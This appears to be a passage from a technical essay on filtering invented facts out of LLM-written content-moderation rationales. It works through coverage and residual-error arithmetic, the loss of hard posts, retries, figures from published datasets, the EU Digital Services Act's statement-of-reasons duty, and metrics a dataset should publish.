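- *h*, the invention rate, is the share of rationales that contain an invented fact before filtering.
- *s*, the detection rate, is the share of those rationales that the filter discards.
- *f*, the false-discard rate, is the share of sound rationales that the filter discards.

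Coverage, the share of posts that still have a rationale, is then

coverage = *h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)

The first term stands for the inventions that slip through and the second for the sound rationales that survive. The residual rate, the share of kept rationales that still contain an invented fact, is

residual rate = *h*(1 − *s*) / coverage

Suppose a model explains 1,000 posts, with *h* = 10%, *s* = 80% and *f* = 10%.

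| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an invented fact | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Sound | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| All | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 83%, and the residual rate is 2.4% (20 of the 830 rationales kept). The filter wrongly discards only one sound rationale in ten, but sound rationales are nine times as common here as unsound ones, so more than half of the discarded rationales were sound.

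The next table changes one or two of the rates.

| Change | Coverage | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 2.4% |
| Model invents less (*h* = 5%) | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| Filter detects more (*s* = 90%) | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| Filter makes fewer false discards (*f* = 5%) | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Filter is stricter (*s* = 90%, *f* = 20%) | 73.0% | 1.4% |

Tightening a filter usually produces the result in the last row, because a lower tolerance for doubt catches more inventions but also more fair inferences. Halving the invention rate is the only change in the table that clearly improves both figures. This is the main argument for better prompts, and for training a model to make supported claims, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues did, provided the model doesn't just say less.

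The false-discard rate is measured over whole rationales, but automatic checkers judge individual claims. If a checker wrongly rejects one sound claim in ten, independently each time, a rationale with five sound claims has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of passing. A team that discards a rationale whenever one claim fails would lose 41% of such rationales. Deleting only the failed claim avoids most of that loss.

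### Hard posts drop out first

An average invention rate hides large differences between posts. Suppose 90% of posts are easy, with an invention rate of 5%, and 10% are hard, with a rate of 55%. The average is still 10%, and the filter is the same as before.

| | Easy posts | Hard posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Coverage | 86.5% | 51.5% | 83.0% |
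| Share after filtering | 93.8% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Residual rate | 1.2% | 21.4% | 2.4% |

Nearly half of the hard posts lose their rationale, and one in five of the remaining rationales for hard posts contains an invented fact. The overall figures don't show either problem. The real skew is probably larger, because checkers tend to reject sound readings of sarcasm and implied insults. If the false-discard rate were 30% for hard posts, only 42.5% of them would keep a rationale.

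The clearest measurements of this skew come from mathematics, where a program can compare a model's solution with a known answer. *DART-Math* (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a training set of filtered, model-generated solutions. The share of problems from the hardest level was 51.1% lower than in the original collection, because the model had often failed to produce any correct solution to those problems. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) used two critics to reject faulty problems and found that the rejected ones were consistently rated as more complex. As complexity rose, the critics had to reject more to achieve the same gain in accuracy.

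Sarcasm has no answer key, so the size of the effect may differ for content labels. But the same cause should apply, because models guess most often on the posts that are hardest to explain. Filtering can therefore remove much of a dataset's coded hate while its total size still looks adequate.

### More attempts at the same post

A team can recover lost coverage by asking the model for a new rationale whenever the filter discards one. With up to three independent attempts, a post ends up without a rationale only if all three fail. The chance of that is 0.135³, or 0.2%, for easy posts and 0.485³, or 11.4%, for hard posts. Coverage rises from 83% to 98.6%, but the residual rate also rises, from 2.4% to 3.0%.

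Retries increase the share of kept rationales that are for hard posts, and these rationales are the least reliable. Of 1,000 posts, 170 need a second attempt, and 49 of those are hard. A third attempt is needed for 40, of which 24 are hard. The filter itself has not become worse. A kept rationale still has a 1.2% chance of containing an invented fact if the post is easy and a 21.4% chance if it is hard.

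This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that misreads a post once may well misread it again, and a checker may also repeat its verdict.

| Attempts | Coverage | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83.0% | 2.4% |
| Up to three, all independent | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Up to three, model repeats its error but checker judges afresh | 94.8% | 5.1% |
| Up to three, model and checker both repeat themselves | 83.0% | 2.4% |

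In the third row, a post's rationale is either sound on every attempt or invented on every attempt. The checker catches an invention 80% of the time, so the probability that it misses one within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Retries are most harmful in this case because each one gives the checker another chance to pass an invention by random mistake, while in the fourth row they only waste time.

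*What to Practice and What to Trust* (2026) reports a rare count of successive attempts, from image generation. A model drew eight images for each of 1,000 prompts, and a check found a matching image for 917 of them. If the remaining 83 prompts had been no harder than the rest, a second round would have solved about 76, but it solved 29. A third round solved 28, and the last 26 succeeded only after rewording. Failures therefore clustered on particular prompts. For a post, the equivalent of rewording would be to add the thread or a glossary entry before trying again, or to remove the question that the model answered with an invented fact.

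TARGE re-prompts a model until the words it chooses are close enough to the human highlights. It has no stated limit on attempts, so every post eventually passes. Hashir et al. don't report how many attempts the posts needed, so readers can't tell how much of the gain in similarity came from a few posts that needed many attempts.

### HateCOT's fourth explanation

Keeping several rationales per post differs from retrying because all of them enter the dataset. Nghiem and Daumé tested how many to keep for HateCOT. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write four rationales for each post in a trial sample, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one to four of them, and tested how well it classified posts from three other datasets. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all labels.

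| Explanations per post | HateCheck | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.549 | 0.480 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.534 | 0.516 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 0.597 | 0.477 | 0.646 |
| 4 | 0.783 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.618 |

The researchers chose three explanations. They attributed the drop in score at four to declining output quality, which they had noticed when reading the explanations. The scores only weakly support that. Nearly all of the drop comes from HateCheck, while the score on HateXplain rose slightly. Four explanations drawn independently from the same prompt should also be equally good on average, so a decline would need another cause, such as a request that each differ from the earlier ones. The table gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between training runs.

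Writing several explanations per post also raises the chance that at least one contains an invented fact. At a residual rate of 2.4% per explanation, about 7% of posts with three independent explanations would be affected.

Nghiem and Daumé started with 1,000 posts from each of eight datasets, added about 1,800 more from each, and collected three explanations per post. That suggests 67,200 items (2,800 × 8 × 3), but they released 52,137. They do not say whether the discard rules removed the other 15,063. If so, the discard rate was 22%.

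The trial suggests another explanation. Only 200 of each dataset's first 1,000 posts were neutral, and the researchers found that equal numbers of neutral and offensive posts worked best. A balanced selection from the first 1,000 would have contained 400 posts. Adding 1,800 makes 2,200 per dataset, or 52,800 in total, within 1.3% of the released number. Individual datasets don't match exactly, ranging from 1,678 to 2,424 posts.

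The distribution is also evidence against heavy filtering for invented facts. Three of the datasets recorded only targets, which left GPT-3.5-Turbo the most to guess, so a filter should have removed the most from them. Yet they are among the four largest contributors to HateCOT. It therefore seems more likely that most of the gap comes from selection before the explanations were written, and 22% should not be quoted as HateCOT's discard rate.

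### Reported discard rates in moderation

In *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of T5, explained 384 posts from HateXplain. The prompt supplied the human label, and the researchers wanted to compare explanations that argued for the same label. Only 342 posts (89%) qualified, because the output for the other 42 gave a different label despite the instruction.

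This loss comes from label agreement alone, before any check for invented facts. It also meant that when crowdworkers later compared the two models' explanations, they saw only posts where the models had agreed with the human label. The results therefore provide little evidence about the posts where a forced justification was most likely.

Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report the larger count in *From Recognition to Reasoning*. For MemeMind, a dataset of 43,223 memes, they had GPT-4o write a description, a check against five categories of harm, and a verdict. Two other models, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked the annotations and found 88.6% of them consistent. The remaining 11.4% went to experts, who redid them from scratch and also corrected errors in 16% of the annotations that had passed.

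A team without those experts might have dropped the rejected 11.4% and released the rest, with 88.6% coverage and a 16% residual error rate. Errors that passed the filter made up 14.2% of all annotations (0.886 × 16%). If every rejected annotation was faulty, the models caught 11.4 of every 25.6 errors, so their detection rate was at most 45%. These errors include wrong verdicts as well as wrong descriptions, so the rate for invented facts alone could be higher or lower.

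The published examples of corrected memes suggest which content a filter might remove. Two memes that models had marked as harmful were a joke about using plastic bottles as protection during the pandemic and a factual account of the founding of the US Republican Party. Models had also passed as harmless a Chinese meme whose punchline is having no breasts and one that contrasts Julian Assange with Mark Zuckerberg. These are only four cases, but a filter would probably leave less self-deprecating humour, politics and unstated insult in the data. Neither project reports its losses in enough detail to calculate the skew by post difficulty.

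### How much a smaller training set matters

Losing rationales may matter very little to someone training a classifier. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guard models at NVIDIA on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written with the correct label in its prompt. They read 100 samples and found repetition, excessive length and open references to the label, so they built a filter that checked for these faults and triggered new attempts. They then compared training sets of different sizes.

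| Training data | F1 on safety tests | F1 on custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, full set | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| 500 samples with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| 5,000 samples with reasoning | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Full set with reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Full set, hard samples added again | 0.848 | 0.875 |

Beyond 5,000 samples, more reasoning barely helped. But the smaller sets were random selections, while a filter removes hard posts in particular. The last row suggests that hard posts are worth slightly more than average. To find them, the researchers had a trained model classify each sample four times. It was right every time for 85% of the samples. They counted a sample as hard if the model got it right only two or three times. Adding these hard samples again improved the safety score by less than one point, a small gain but larger than the usual variation between repeated tests.

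None of the models in this comparison were trained on unfiltered reasoning, so the filter's effect can't be determined from the scores. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) compared training on filtered and unfiltered examples for mathematical reasoning. On the hardest problems, the success rate was 23% with filtering and 16% without. A filter can therefore help with hard problems even if it removes many of them, at least where it can check answers reliably.

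It is also uncertain how much rationales help a classifier. With MemeMind's corrected annotations, Gu and colleagues reached an F1 score of 85.7, against 82.5 for the same method with labels alone. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, adding reasoning from GPT-4.1 raised macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.78 on English memes and from 0.51 to 0.54 on Arabic ones. But *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) trained guard models on the same 127,465 examples with and without the reasoning, three times per setting, and describes its central result as null.

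*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. A rationale has many more words than a label, so it dominates the training signal. The researchers collected 252,507 rationales for Chinese text-classification and comprehension tasks. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 73.4% when trained only on labels and 68.1% when trained to give the label and then a rationale. When the researchers calculated the label and rationale errors separately and added them, the average rose to 77.0%.

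Removing a doubtful rationale but keeping the post's label may not harm a classifier at all. It does more harm to a model that has to write explanations itself, because that model then has fewer training examples for the posts that need explaining.

### What can replace a discarded rationale

Having the model try again takes the least effort and suits random errors. The four-way test by Sreedhar and colleagues suggests that another attempt is reasonable if the model sometimes produces a sound rationale for a post. If it never does, a person should review the label and the missing context.

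Editing an explanation keeps the parts that were right. For the dataset in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), GPT-4o drafted the reasons a meme was hateful as short verb-object phrases, with a limit of 30 words. People who were shown the target and type of attack then corrected the phrases. Such phrases leave little room for an invented backstory, but they also omit the steps that connect a coded joke to its meaning. Editors, like reviewers, should read the post before the draft.

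A model can do the editing too. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer questions about supplied passages. If its reasoning led to a wrong answer, a second model received the correct answer and repaired the reasoning against the passages. Repair can therefore recover questions that would be lost if a filter kept only drafts with correct answers. The researchers accepted a repaired version if a copy of the small model could find the right answer when shown the reasoning. They acknowledge that passing this test does not prove that each step is correct. In moderation, this kind of repair would also bring back the pressure to justify a given label, so every repaired rationale needs a new check that its claims are supported.

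**A human-written rationale** is the safest choice for hard posts and the slowest. In the example above, 170 of the 1,000 posts have no rationale after one attempt. If a person needs five minutes per rationale and invents nothing, writing the missing ones takes about 14 hours, and 20 inventions remain in the collection. If the model gets three independent attempts first, a person has only 14 posts left to write, which takes a little over an hour, but 29 inventions remain. The team saves 13 hours but ends up with nine more invented facts, which may be acceptable in training data but is harder to defend when each invention goes to the person who wrote the post.

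Giving only the label and the policy clause leaves little to invent, because they contain no claim about the post beyond the verdict. This is often a good fallback in training data, though it can narrow what a model learns. When Li and colleagues trained a model on answers without reasoning, its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 56.2% on the type of question it had practised but fell from 51.6% to 47.9% on another type. Training on their selected and repaired reasoning raised accuracy to 58.4% and 68.6%, respectively. The label and clause may also be enough for a moderator who can see the post, but someone whose post was removed learns only which rule applied, not what in the post broke it.

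A team can also let the model decline to explain a label. In *AutoRefine* (2026), which concerns automatic code review, the model is given the label marked as correct and must explain it from the material, correct it, or answer "SKIP". The system drops skipped samples from later steps. According to the paper, a label may be impossible to explain because it is wrong or because the material lacks the evidence. Both problems are common with posts. Dropping skipped posts without review would therefore remove hard and mislabelled posts together, while sending them to a person would separate the two.

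Discarded rationales can be useful as negative examples. Nghiem and colleagues had their models justify wrong labels, then trained them to prefer the explanations for the right ones. On HateXplain, this raised Llama's macro-F1 from 0.58 to 0.64. This training teaches a model which label to argue for, but it prefers an explanation of the right label even if that explanation contains an invented fact. To discourage invention, a team could pair each faulty rationale with a version from which an editor has removed only the invented claim.

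### When the law requires a reason

A platform cannot always leave out an explanation. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or against their terms. The duty applies to removing or demoting posts and to suspending payments or accounts. There are exceptions, such as for high-volume deceptive commercial content.

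The statement must set out the facts and circumstances behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it. It must also mention any use of automated means and the ways to contest the decision. A label with a clause number is probably not enough, because it gives neither the facts nor the explanation. Adding an invented fact doesn't fix this, because the statement would then misrepresent what the decision was based on.

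The law doesn't require a model to write the reason, so a moderator can quote the offending words and add one sentence on how they break the rule. For restricted posts, people therefore need to review the 17% that a filter leaves without a rationale. These are more difficult than usual, since hard posts make up 29% of them but only 10% of all posts in the example. If nobody can state a supported reason for a restriction, the platform should reconsider it. Posts that stay up unrestricted need no statement, so a platform can discard their rationales more freely.

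### Figures to publish

Average quality scores cannot replace counts, even when they are as high as the 4.56 to 4.82 out of 5 that two judging models gave for faithfulness to the traces from GPT-4.1 in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. A dataset or platform should publish:

- **Coverage:** the number of posts that entered the process and the number that ended with a rationale, by label, language and difficulty. Disagreement among annotators can serve as a rough measure of difficulty.
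- **Discards by rule:** how many rationales each rule removed, including those the team later replaced.
- **Residual rate:** the share of kept rationales with an invented fact in a random sample that people checked, with the sample size and the reviewers' catch rate.
- **False discards:** the share of discarded rationales that a second reviewer found sound, again from a random sample.
- **Attempts:** how many kept rationales came from a first, second or later attempt.
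- **Replacements:** how many rationales people edited or wrote, and how many posts have only a label.

The first four are enough to recover the rates behind them. If coverage is *c*, the residual rate is *r*, and a share *d* of the discarded rationales was sound, then after a single attempt

*h* = *cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

*s* = (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*) / *h*

*f* = (1 − *c*)*d* / (1 − *h*)

With *c* = 83%, *r* = 2.4% and *d* = 53%, these give the worked example's 10%, 80% and 10%. Someone who wants to reuse the dataset can then judge whether its rationales are reliable because the model rarely invented facts or because a strict filter removed the difficult posts.
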